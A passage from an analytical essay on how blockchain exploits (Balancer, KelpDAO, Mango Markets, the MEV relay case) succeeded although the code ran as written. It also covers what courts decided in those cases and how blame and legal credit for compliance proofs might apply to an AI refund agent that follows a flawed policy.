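The attackers exploited a slight underpricing of swaps by first reducing the pools to tiny balances. Balancer let users make many swaps in one batch and settle only at the end, so the attackers could borrow pool shares and trade them for nearly all the tokens in a pool. They then repeated small, slightly underpriced swaps dozens of times until the calculated value of a share collapsed. Finally, they bought back the shares they owed at the lower price and kept the difference. ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack* reports that Balancer's developers gave the same basic cause.

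#### What had been proved

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains what the firm had proved about these pools in 2022:

- Users' balances of pool shares never add up to more than the total number of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a matching increase in the pool's assets.

Neither property limits how much a series of swaps can remove from a pool. Suppose a pool has 100 shares and $1,000 of tokens, and an attacker uses underpriced swaps to remove $300. Users still hold no more than 100 shares and nobody has created any, so both properties remain true, but the value of each share has fallen from $10 to $7.

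Certora names two properties that would have exposed the flaw. Swapping one token for another and back should never yield a profit, and no user's operation should lower the value of a share. Certora had not proved either property for these pools. It had also replaced some of their arithmetic with a simplified model, which can hide small rounding errors.

Even afterwards, people overstated the theorem. Rekt reports that Certora had proved the number of shares could never exceed the pool's assets, but the first property compares shares only with other shares.

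#### Whether the proof made people less careful

Balancer's developers had a sound principle that rounding should favour the pool. They knowingly made an exception here, commenting in the code that they expected the effect to be minimal. In an earlier version of the comment, they also wrote that there would be no rounding error unless someone overrode the scaling function. According to Brener and colleagues, developers overrode it in July 2021 for one type of pool, and on 20 September for the type that lost most of the money. OpenZeppelin had finished its second audit ten days before the September change.

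According to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the firm's auditors reported the same rounding flaw in a different type of pool in October 2021. They couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it, so they marked it "undetermined severity" and recommended extensive automated testing. They reviewed the vulnerable pools in September 2022, but the mathematical library behind the flaw was out of scope.

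These firms had all audited Balancer and had reason to stress what they were not hired to check. Their accounts are consistent with each other, but they don't show that the proof reduced scrutiny. The flaw and the first warning about it both came before the proof, and Balancer kept paying for audits and bug bounties.

Records of two decisions could show more. The first was to leave the library out of the 2022 review. A note saying that Certora had already covered the mathematics would support the replacement hypothesis, but one citing a tight budget would not. The second was whether to recheck the old pools, which still held customers' money, after the team and Certora had looked closely at rounding in the next version of Balancer. An investigator would want to know whether anyone rechecked them, and if not, whether the old proof was the reason.

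### KelpDAO: one valid signature

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which represents a claim on ether and similar assets. Its bridge lets people use rsETH on other blockchains by locking the original tokens on Ethereum and issuing the same number elsewhere. When a user destroys those new tokens, the bridge releases the originals.

The contract on Ethereum can't see other blockchains, so an outside service has to confirm that the tokens are gone. LayerZero, the company whose messaging system Kelp used, lets each application choose how many of these services, called verifiers, must agree. Kelp's bridge required only one, which LayerZero ran itself. In effect, the rule was:

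for every release *r*: LayerZero's verifier has signed the message that requests *r*

What people wanted was different:

for every release *r*: someone has destroyed the same number of tokens on the other blockchain

The two rules give the same result only while the verifier signs true messages. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers, whom its investigators link to North Korea, made the verifier sign a false one. In March 2026 they tricked a LayerZero developer into installing malware, which gave them access to the company's cloud systems. They altered two servers that supplied the verifier with data about other blockchains, while LayerZero's monitoring tools still received correct answers. On 18 April they overwhelmed the outside servers that the verifier used as a cross-check, leaving it with only the two altered ones.

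The verifier then signed a request to release 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) confirms that nobody had destroyed any matching tokens. The contract released the tokens as designed because the signature was genuine and only one was required.

#### Two accounts of the same setting

The day after the attack, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) said that the protocol had "functioned exactly as intended" and blamed Kelp for using a single verifier against LayerZero's advice. Kelp replied that the single-verifier setup was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero's staff had approved it. *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, by yyctrader, reports that Kelp published screenshots of the approval and cited data indicating that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active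 applications used one verifier. Unchained reports that Kelp's memo also says the two companies reviewed the setup in eight meetings over about two and a half years.

On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) apologised for its communications and admitted that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. Its full report ten days later still found no failure in the protocol and added that Kelp had reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one. Both sides could be partly right, since Kelp might have made the change with the approval of LayerZero's staff. The blockchain's record should show when the setting was changed and by which account, but not what the two companies discussed.

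The full report is a useful model for other investigations because it lists five layers of protection, who was responsible for each, and whether it held. Kelp's choice of a single verifier and LayerZero's defences around its servers failed outright. The wait for transactions to become final was useless once the data were false. The verifier's keys and the contract's signature check held.

But LayerZero drew up the table itself, which has no row for the company's decision to act as sole verifier for anyone who asked. LayerZero now refuses such requests. Investigators can look for omissions like this by listing everything the parties changed after a loss and checking that each change has a row.

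#### Earlier approvals and shorter reviews

The clearest evidence of reduced scrutiny comes from Aave, a lending service that accepted rsETH as security for loans. In January 2025, ACI (2025), in *[ARFC] Onboard rsETH to Arbitrum and Base V3 Instances* proposed accepting it on two more blockchains. Reviewers did find problems, including an old function that would have let whoever controlled a certain account take all the funds in a contract. Kelp fixed that function.

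Another reviewer noticed that Kelp relied on LayerZero's verifier and suggested adding others. The suggestion is the last item under "Miscellaneous aspects" in *rsETH (Arbitrum and Base) technical analysis*, just before the conclusion that there was "no major blocker for listing". Aave's voters approved the proposal, and nobody made fixing this weakness a condition.

Later reviews largely took the bridge for granted. In May, LlamaRisk (2025), in *[Direct to AIP] Onboard rsETH to Aave V3 Linea Instance* reasoned that the bridge added little risk because Aave already accepted many tokens that used the same standard. In October, ACI (2025), in *[Direct to AIP] Onboard rsETH to Aave V3 Avalanche Instance* proposed skipping the full process because Aave had already approved rsETH elsewhere. In that discussion, LlamaRisk repeated its point about the standard and cited five audits of rsETH's code.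 Neither of its reviews mentions the number of verifiers.

These documents are the kind of evidence an investigator needs because they predate the loss and give earlier approvals as a reason to check less. They concern approvals and audits rather than a compliance proof, which the bridge did not have. The reviewers still checked other things, such as whether Aave could sell rsETH quickly if a borrower defaulted. To show that the approvals caused the omission, an investigator would have to compare these reviews with reviews of similar tokens that were new to Aave.

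The code audits couldn't have made up for the omission. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) notes that the number of verifiers was a setting outside the audits' scope. Runtime Verification sells the kind of modelling it recommends, but LayerZero's report also attributes the weakness to the setting and the servers and finds no fault in the contract.

The five questions give different answers for the three losses:

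| | The DAO | Balancer | KelpDAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Held | Held | Held: the contract got the one signature it required |
| Surroundings | Held | Failed: a new type of pool made the rounding error matter | Failed: the verifier received false data |
| Formal rules | None apart from the code, which paid one share repeatedly | The proved properties did not cover rounding | One signature stood in for the destruction of tokens |
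| Written policy | Sound, but ranked below the code | Sound, with an exception for this rounding | Disputed: LayerZero advised several verifiers, while Kelp says one was the default |
| Intent | Leave with your own share | No profit from swapping back and forth | Release only what someone has destroyed elsewhere; who accepted the risk of one verifier is disputed |
| Had trust reduced scrutiny? | Possibly, after the June warning | No public evidence | Probably, in Aave's later reviews |

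### Would "spec is law" have stopped them?

The venture capital firm a16z crypto has proposed replacing "code is law" with "spec is law". Noda describes the idea in *From 'Code Is Law' to 'Spec Is Law'*, written for BlockEden, which sells blockchain services. Developers would state the safety properties that a whole system must keep and try to prove them before launch. The contract would then check the same properties during every transaction and cancel any that broke one. This could stop even a new kind of attack, because the contract would check the transaction's result, whatever method the attacker used.

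This would have worked for The DAO if somebody had written a rule that no investor can take out more than their share. That rule is much shorter than the code and would have caught the theft even if nobody had foreseen repeated withdrawals.

Whether a formal specification would catch the flaw in Balancer depended on which properties the developers chose. Balancer had a formal specification that missed the flaw, although Noda argues that one would have caught it "by definition". The attack would have passed even if the contract had checked Certora's two proved properties during every transaction, but a rule that the value of a share must not fall would have stopped it.

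Even that rule needs care. Honest swaps can also cause tiny rounding losses, so the developers might allow a fall of up to 0.01% per transaction. An attacker who stayed just within that limit 1,000 times would leave each share with:

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905 of its original value

The pool would lose 9.5% even though every transaction passed, as with the shop's forty refunds. According to Noda, a16z expects the remaining attacks to be tiny or extremely hard to carry out, but tiny attacks can add up. Transaction fees might make this one unprofitable. A second limit, on the total fall per day, would also help, but someone would have to think of adding it.

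KelpDAO is the hardest case. Its developers could easily have specified that the bridge must release only as many tokens as someone has destroyed elsewhere. But the contract on Ethereum can't check this itself, so it would have had to rely on a verifier, and its only verifier was signing false messages. More verifiers would have made the attack harder, but enforcing the rule would still have depended on their reports.

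A cap on daily withdrawals doesn't need outside information. According to the technical analysis for Aave, Kelp already limited new deposits in one of its other contracts to 500 rsETH a day. With the same limit on withdrawals, the attacker would have needed 233 days to take 116,500 rsETH. A busy bridge would need a much higher cap, and some honest customers would have to wait.

"Spec is law" moves much of the problem to the specification, where it may be easier to solve. *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, by Nethermind, a firm that discloses that it sells verification, describes a project in which writing down what a system should do exposed a rounding error and a fault that could lock out a legitimate user, before anyone had tried to prove anything. The proposal could increase scrutiny if people have to state the properties themselves, but it probably won't if they copy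 a standard list.

Noda also suggests that developers should be liable when their system departs from its published specification, but not for every exploit the specification doesn't cover. This rule would give developers a reason to publish as few properties as possible. It would also let an attacker repeat the argument in the open letter to The DAO, citing the specification instead of the code.

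## Deciding who is responsible when the rules were followed

Identifying the rule that allowed the loss doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Courts have heard several related cases since 2020 in which someone made a fortune from an automated system that ran exactly as written. Most of the defendants had exploited the system, like the shop's fraudster, but the outcomes still matter to people who write rules, because when the exploiter keeps the money, someone else bears the loss.

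### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading platform that ran on smart contracts. Users could borrow against the value of their positions, including contracts that followed the price of the platform's own token, MNGO. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* sets out how Avraham Eisenberg used this in October 2022:

1. He opened two accounts and took opposite positions, so that one gained if MNGO rose and the other gained if it fell.
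2. He bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges, which drove up the price.
3. He borrowed against the account that had gained.
4. He sold his MNGO, the price fell, and he borrowed against the other account too.

To see why this paid, suppose the first account held contracts on 100 million tokens at 4 cents each, and the price rose to 54 cents. The account would show a profit of:

100,000,000 × ($0.54 − $0.04) = $50 million

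The platform counted that profit as security for a loan, even though nobody could have sold so many tokens at 54 cents. Eisenberg borrowed over $100 million, nearly everything on the platform. He publicly called his conduct "legal open market actions".

A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions, but not all for the same reason.

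The judge vacated the two commodities convictions for improper venue. Eisenberg had not been in New York, and the prosecutors' best links to the city were one Mango user who lived there and a New York company that supplied technology to one of the exchanges. The judge did find that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. He did not acquit Eisenberg of these charges, so prosecutors elsewhere could potentially bring them again.

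The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. That crime requires a material false statement, and the judge found insufficient evidence of one. Mango Markets had no terms of service, no ban on manipulation and, in his view, no rule that borrowers must repay. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had implied his collateral was valuable by pressing a button marked "borrow". But the platform itself measured the collateral, and the judge thought the button could have said "access collateral" instead.

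The government appealed. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that prosecutors argued in a December 2025 brief that "borrow" plainly means intending to repay. They also cited the platform's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan, and pointed out that people controlled the platform and paused it once they saw what Eisenberg was doing.

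Much of this dispute is about which document was the policy. If the user guide counts, Mango had a written policy that borrowers repay, which its formal rules failed to enforce. Otherwise, only the code counts, and there was no such policy to break.

### The trap for trading bots

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum known as "sandwich" bots. When such a bot detects someone's pending order for a token, it buys the token first, then sells it immediately after that order has pushed up the price. This strategy only works if the three trades run in that order.

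Ethereum records trades in blocks, and a computer called a validator adds each block. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which lets a specialist assemble the block and a relay pass it on. The validator first sees only a summary, called a header, and must sign it before the relay reveals the trades. This is supposed to stop the validator from rearranging them.

The brothers ran more than a dozen validators and waited for one to get its turn. They then offered eight bait purchases of tokens that few people trade, and the bots placed orders to buy about $25 million of those tokens first. The brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields, so it revealed the block anyway. The brothers replaced their bait purchases with sales, took the bots' money and left them with tokens they couldn't resell.

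Their lawyers told the jury that this was "like stealing a base in baseball", Blockworks reported. Prosecutors called it a bait and switch. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jurors deliberated for three days without agreeing, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025.

At a hearing the next year, both sides argued about what counts as a rule. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the defence said neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service. Clarke asked about the penalty Ethereum automatically imposed on the brothers for the bad signature: "Does that operate like a rule?" Their lawyer replied that it was only a disincentive. The prosecutor cited MEV-Boost's specifications, which stated that the software was designed to prevent validators from modifying blocks. Its developers had also fixed the bug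 within 24 hours.

On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, quotes her finding that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". Because the relay never checked them, they couldn't be a material misrepresentation. She accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost, but that didn't make it fraud. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports her warning that the court was not deciding "whether the Peraire-Buenos' conduct was right or moral", or whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not charged them under.

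Oddly, this reasoning means that a missing check can help the person who exploits it. Suppose the shop's fraudster had falsely told the refund agent that the goods were in the post. The formal policy uses only the order's age and the amount, so the fraudster's lawyer could cite the shop's own proof to argue that the lie made no difference. A court might well reject this argument, since a shop normally has terms of sale, and the test in American law is generally whether a false statement *could* have influenced the decision. But the shop would be in a stronger position if its rules had included a check on the goods.

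### Platypus and Quoine

A French court reached a similar result in a case about Platypus, a lending service on the Avalanche blockchain that lost about $8.5 million in February 2023. Platypus let users borrow against their deposits and withdraw those deposits through an emergency function. The function checked that a user's loan was within its limit, then returned the whole deposit without requiring repayment. The attacker took out a very short loan elsewhere, deposited the money, borrowed against it and then withdrew the deposit. Most of the proceeds got stuck in his own contract, which had no way to pay them out.

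In December 2023, a criminal court in Paris acquitted him and his brother. Because he had called functions open to everyone, the court did not treat this as breaking into a computer system. It also did not find the deception that French law requires for fraud. As in the American cases, the court was ruling on particular criminal offences, which was a separate matter from whether he owed Platypus the money.

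In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a contract dispute between a currency exchange and a trading firm. In April 2017, Quoine, the exchange, had failed to update some of its passwords, which cut its own trading program off from outside prices and left the exchange with very few offers. Meanwhile, its software was forcing customers with risky loans to buy ether. B2C2's program, which asked 10 bitcoin for each ether whenever it lacked good market data, sold about 309 ether at that price, roughly 250 times the going rate.

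Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms said completed trades were final. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake, and a mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it. But programs had made the trades on both sides, and no person knew about the mistake at the time.

The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew and believed, from writing the program up to the moment of the trade. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin to protect the firm when data ran short. He had not planned to profit from other people's errors, so the trades stood and Quoine had to pay. One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing those prices, which was obviously that something had gone wrong.

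The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, like a hand-written gate on tool calls. A language model doesn't work like that, so it is hard to say what its developer "knew" about a particular refund. But somebody wrote or approved the formal policy on a known date, and a court could ask whether that person knew it allowed forty refunds to one customer.

### Do these cases make code law?

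People who defend "code is law" can fairly count the acquittals as wins, but the decisions rest on narrower grounds:

| Case | Result | Main reason | Not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango Markets | Wire fraud acquittal; two other convictions vacated | No false statement; wrong venue | Whether another district could convict him of manipulation |
| Peraire-Bueno | Acquittal | The relay never read the false fields | Whether the conduct broke other laws |
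| Platypus | Acquittal | Open functions; no deception of the required kind | Whether he owed the money |
| Quoine v B2C2 | The exchange had to pay | Trades were final, and the programmer had not known of a mistake | How to treat programs that are not deterministic |

The two American judges both treated the platforms' lack of terms of service as important, which suggests that written terms could have changed the result. If code really were law, they would have had no reason to care about such terms. In *Quoine*, B2C2 won partly because of written terms. The DAO's terms did put the code first, but no court ever ruled on them.

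What a platform's code allowed also mattered little outside that platform. WilmerHale notes that Mango's users could base their expectations of each other on what its software allowed, but that this did not excuse manipulating prices on three other exchanges.

Other people have gone to prison for exploiting smart contracts. Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, fed false price data to a cryptocurrency exchange in 2022, and its contract paid him about $9 million in fees he hadn't earned. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud, so no court had to rule on a "code is law" defence, and he received a three-year sentence in 2024. Unlike Eisenberg, Ahmed also supplied false data that the contract relied on, a difference that fits the judges' reasoning.

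Unless a higher court disagrees, the American rulings establish that fraud law won't reliably protect a company from gaps in its own rules. A shop that forgot to limit refunds, for example, can't assume a prosecutor will get its money back.

### How people assign blame

The jurors were less forgiving than the judges. One jury convicted Eisenberg on every count, and the other couldn't agree on a verdict for the brothers. But both cases involved people who had deliberately set out to exploit a system, so experiments are better evidence of how people judge someone who merely followed advice or delegated a decision.

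Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor as jurors might. Each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who followed the advice seemed less liable than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting it and giving the standard treatment did not reduce doctors' perceived liability in the same way.

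A clerk who watches the refund agent faces a comparable choice. If they let a twelfth refund through because it passed every check, they can say they followed the system, but if they stop it and the customer turns out to be honest, they have overruled a system proved to follow its policy on the basis of a hunch. People who expect to be judged this way have a reason to go along with the agent, so the way outsiders assign blame could also reduce scrutiny. But the study concerned advice on a medical decision, and its participants gave individual opinions without deliberating as a jury.

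Delegation can also protect the person who delegates from punishment. In an experiment reported in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), one player could divide money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to someone else. The players who lost out could then pay to punish the others. If the second person chose the unfair division, the punishment fell mostly on them rather than on the player who had delegated. A laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) suggests that people avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

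That could help the shop's manager. A machine is hard to punish, and people in the experiment did not transfer all the missing punishment back to whoever had chosen to use it. But neither experiment involved a third party who could prove that the machine had obeyed its instructions. Such proof might draw attention back to the instructions and the person who wrote them.

The form of those instructions also affects how honestly people behave. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, which gave them a reason to lie. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, and fewer than 20% when they could just set a goal, such as more profit or more accuracy. Apparently people find it easier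 to ask for profit than to write an explicit rule for misreporting rolls.

This is a reason to use formal policies even without proofs. A manager who tells an agent to "keep refunds low" can avoid thinking about how it will do so, which is harder when the manager must approve a rule that refuses every refund after 30 days, even if the parcel arrived late. However, about a quarter of delegators in the experiment still cheated with explicit rules, and the experiment did not measure how much other people blamed them.

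None of these studies shows how people judge harm that an agent causes by following somebody else's bad rule. An experiment could test this directly with several versions of the forty refunds. All participants would learn that the agent had followed its policy, some from a formal proof and others from an investigator's report. If the proof changed whom they blamed, they would be responding to the word "proved" rather than to the agent's compliance. The study could also vary whether anyone had warned the manager about repeat claims.

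Participants should rate each party's blame separately. If they had to divide 100 points of blame among the parties, clearing the agent's supplier would leave more points for the others, so the design itself would produce a blame shift.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Popular accounts of both concentrated on the operators' errors, although confusing instruments and automation had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

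A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a closer example of harm done while the rules were followed. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone.

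US safety investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish's idea applies even though the driver was partly to blame. Her mistake was easy to describe and film, while the missing case in the software resulted from many people's work over several years. Awad and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*. They gave people stories about cars with shared control, and people blamed the machine less when both it and the human made an error.

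At the shop, the nearest human would be a clerk who can pause the agent. A compliance proof could hurt the clerk, because once everyone agrees that the software worked, the only remaining explanation may seem to be that somebody should have noticed the problem. It could also help the clerk if the same records show that the clerk's screen displayed forty green ticks and no running total. Whether the clerk could reasonably have noticed depends on what was on that screen, so an investigator should keep a copy of it.

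### Four parties after the forty refunds

A proof can raise or lower the blame on each party, depending on what they knew and promised. Suppose the shop operates the agent, its manager wrote the policy, a supplier developed the software, and an outside certifier confirmed the proof:

| Party | The proof lowers its blame if | The proof raises its blame if |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, as operator | It ran the checks and responded to warnings | It cut the policy review because the agent was "proved" |
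| The manager, as the policy's author | The formal rules departed from a sound written policy | The rules match what the manager wrote and approved |
| The supplier, as developer | The agent did what the shop had asked for | It wrote the rules itself, or knew of the gap from other customers |
| The certifier | It stated clearly what the proof left out | It let buyers think that the policy was sound too |

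These are predictions about what would be reasonable, and people may not follow them.

The proof shouldn't matter much to a customer whom the agent has wronged, however it affects the division of blame inside the group. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. A proof that the chatbot had followed a mistaken policy would hardly have helped, since the policy would have been the airline's.

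It is harder to predict whether the certifier will be held responsible. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The certificate did not mean that anyone had tested the implants. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a body has no general duty to inspect the products, but must act if it has evidence that they may not meet the requirements. French courts reached different conclusions about TÜV Rheinland's liability, and a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that it had been negligent. A certifier of compliance proofs might likewise have no duty to review a refund policy, but be at fault if it noticed the missing limit and said nothing.

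### When the policy's author should take the blame

Building law has long protected contractors who follow bad plans. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a contractor agreed to build a dry dock for the US Navy and moved a sewer exactly as the government's plans required. The sewer later burst and flooded the site because a connecting sewer contained a dam that the plans had not shown. The Supreme Court decided for the contractor. It reasoned that an owner who supplies detailed plans implicitly promises that they are adequate, and that a general clause telling the contractor to inspect the site doesn't cancel that promise.

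The same reasoning supports blaming the author of an agent's policy. The manager knows what fraud looks like in the shop, can change the rule and decides how much risk to accept. The supplier may serve thousands of shops and can't know which of them want a strict refund policy. If the supplier had to pay for losses caused by every gap in its customers' rules, it would have to second-guess every rule, and it might refuse to enforce any unusual policy.

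Two limits on the *Spearin* rule also matter here. A contractor who notices an obvious defect in the plans normally has to point it out. The rule also covers only instructions about how to build something, so a contractor who promises a result, such as a dock that stays dry, takes on the risk of choosing how to achieve it. A supplier who agreed to enforce "under 30 days old and up to $500" could therefore blame the manager, but one who advertised an agent that "prevents refund fraud" would have a much weaker case, even with a perfect proof that the agent followed the policy.

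### When nobody is left

The policy's author may be hard to identify. At the shop, the manager could say that the engineer misread "$500 each", and the engineer could say that the manager approved the final wording. The supplier could say that its agent followed the policy, and the certifier could say that nobody had hired it to examine the policy. All of these statements could be true. KelpDAO and LayerZero had a similar argument over who had chosen to rely on a single verifier.

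Responsibility is harder to assign if a language model drafted the policy, as models already do for formal rules, and a manager approved it without being able to read the formula. The same problem arises with a small shop, which may have accepted the supplier's standard policy because it had no one to write its own. Calling the shop the policy's author would be technically correct but would put the blame on the party that understood the rule least.

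Part of the trouble comes from treating blame as a fixed amount, so that clearing one party means loading it onto another. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a definition without this feature. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch before any other voter became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every voter for the winner is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

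Suppose that the manager, the engineer and a reviewer all overlooked repeat claims, and that the shop would have added a limit if any of them had mentioned it. Each could have prevented the loss alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. Clearing the supplier doesn't change these numbers. If the shop would have added the limit only if two people had objected, *k* would be 1 and each would have a responsibility of 1/2.

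Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility a person should have *expected* to have, given what they believed beforehand. Suppose the reviewer thought there was a 30% chance that the policy lacked an important limit and that approving it would lead to a loss. If their responsibility in that case would be 1, their blame for approving it is 0.3. If the words "proved compliant" had lowered their estimate to 5%, their blame would be 0.05, although the policy was the same and they had reviewed it no better.

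On this measure, misunderstanding a proof can excuse a person. But blame can also depend on what the person should have believed, much as a court may judge a doctor by what a competent doctor would have known. A reviewer who knew what the proof covered would have kept the estimate at 30% unless something else had reassured them, so by this standard the blame for a reviewer who misunderstood it should stay at 0.3.

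## Deciding what legal credit a compliance proof earns

Lawmakers can decide in advance how much a proof counts in court, so judges don't have to work it out case by case. Their choice could affect scrutiny as well as blame. A shop that could end a lawsuit by producing a proof would have less reason to look for the missing limit on refunds.

### Four degrees of credit

| Degree | What the proof does for the defendant | How the other side can still win |
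|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The court weighs it with everything else | By showing that the defendant was careless overall |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the point in the defendant's favour | By producing enough evidence against it |
| Defence | The defendant escapes liability by proving certain conditions | By showing that a condition was not met |
| Immunity | The law bars the claim | Only through an exception, such as recklessness |

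People use "safe harbour" for any of the last three, so it is worth asking which one a proposal offers.

What the credit covers matters even more. Even a presumption that the shop's whole refund system was reasonable could hurt injured people's cases far more than immunity from claims that the agent broke its rules. The presumption would require them to prove that the policy was bad, while the immunity would only block claims that a sound proof already shows to be false.

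### The tugs without radios

The criminal rulings on smart contracts mostly concerned fraud, but a person harmed by a bad policy would usually bring a civil claim. In common-law countries, such claims often depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. A classic American case on reasonable care involved two tugs.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge in each tow. Four other tows had sheltered in the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a radio weather forecast. The masters of the two tugs missed the forecasts because their own radios, the only ones on board, didn't work. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had done what nearly everyone did.

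In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent but is never the measure of prudence, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and the only way to learn of some dangers. A federal statute on ships' radios did not change the result, because it dealt with transmitters, which ships need to call for help, while the tugs had needed receivers to hear the news.

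By the same reasoning, the shop could not defend its policy by showing that other shops also had no limit per customer. Its proof that every refund was under $500 would be accurate but, like a certificate for a transmitter, would concern a different danger. The case could also encourage suppliers to adopt proofs. Hand was willing to find that those who thought a device necessary were right and the others too slack, so once some suppliers check every call, a supplier that doesn't may look careless.

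The barge owners also lost, for a reason relevant to designing a safe harbour. Their contracts excused them if they had used "reasonable means" to make the barges seaworthy, but the court refused to excuse them because they had made only a cursory inspection of the pumps.

Courts have since applied Hand's reasoning to other trades. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of later citations, includes *Helling v. Carey* (1974). In that case, a Washington court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The decision is unusual, since courts tend to defer more to doctors' customs than to tug owners'. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute much as Hand treated custom, as evidence of care that isn't conclusive.

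### The EU AI Act's presumption

The EU's AI Act gives more credit for following a standard, but only in dealings with regulators. Under Article 40, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, high-risk systems that conform to harmonised standards are presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover" them. Harmonised standards are technical standards from recognised European bodies that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

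A compliance proof alone doesn't establish this presumption, because it shows conformity with a company's own policy rather than with a harmonised standard. It could still be useful evidence if a standard required, for example, that a hiring agent stay within documented limits. The presumption also doesn't determine whether the provider must compensate someone the agent has harmed.

The phrase "to the extent" limits the damage a narrow standard can do, but it doesn't help when a standard covers a requirement badly. If a standard treated a written warning about automation bias as enough to satisfy Article 14's duty on human oversight, a provider that gave the warning would be presumed to comply, even though experiments suggest that warnings often do little.

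For now, the presumption of conformity has little practical effect on high-risk systems, because the main duties for these systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. When the European Union postponed those duties in July 2026, it also noted that the Act's codes of practice, which are less formal than standards, do not grant the presumption.

### The EU's new product liability rules

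The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable to compensate people harmed by a defect, even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules.

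The forty refunds fall outside these rules because only natural persons can claim, and the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) excludes pure economic loss. That exclusion also rules out a claim by a customer whose only complaint is that the agent wrongly refused a refund.

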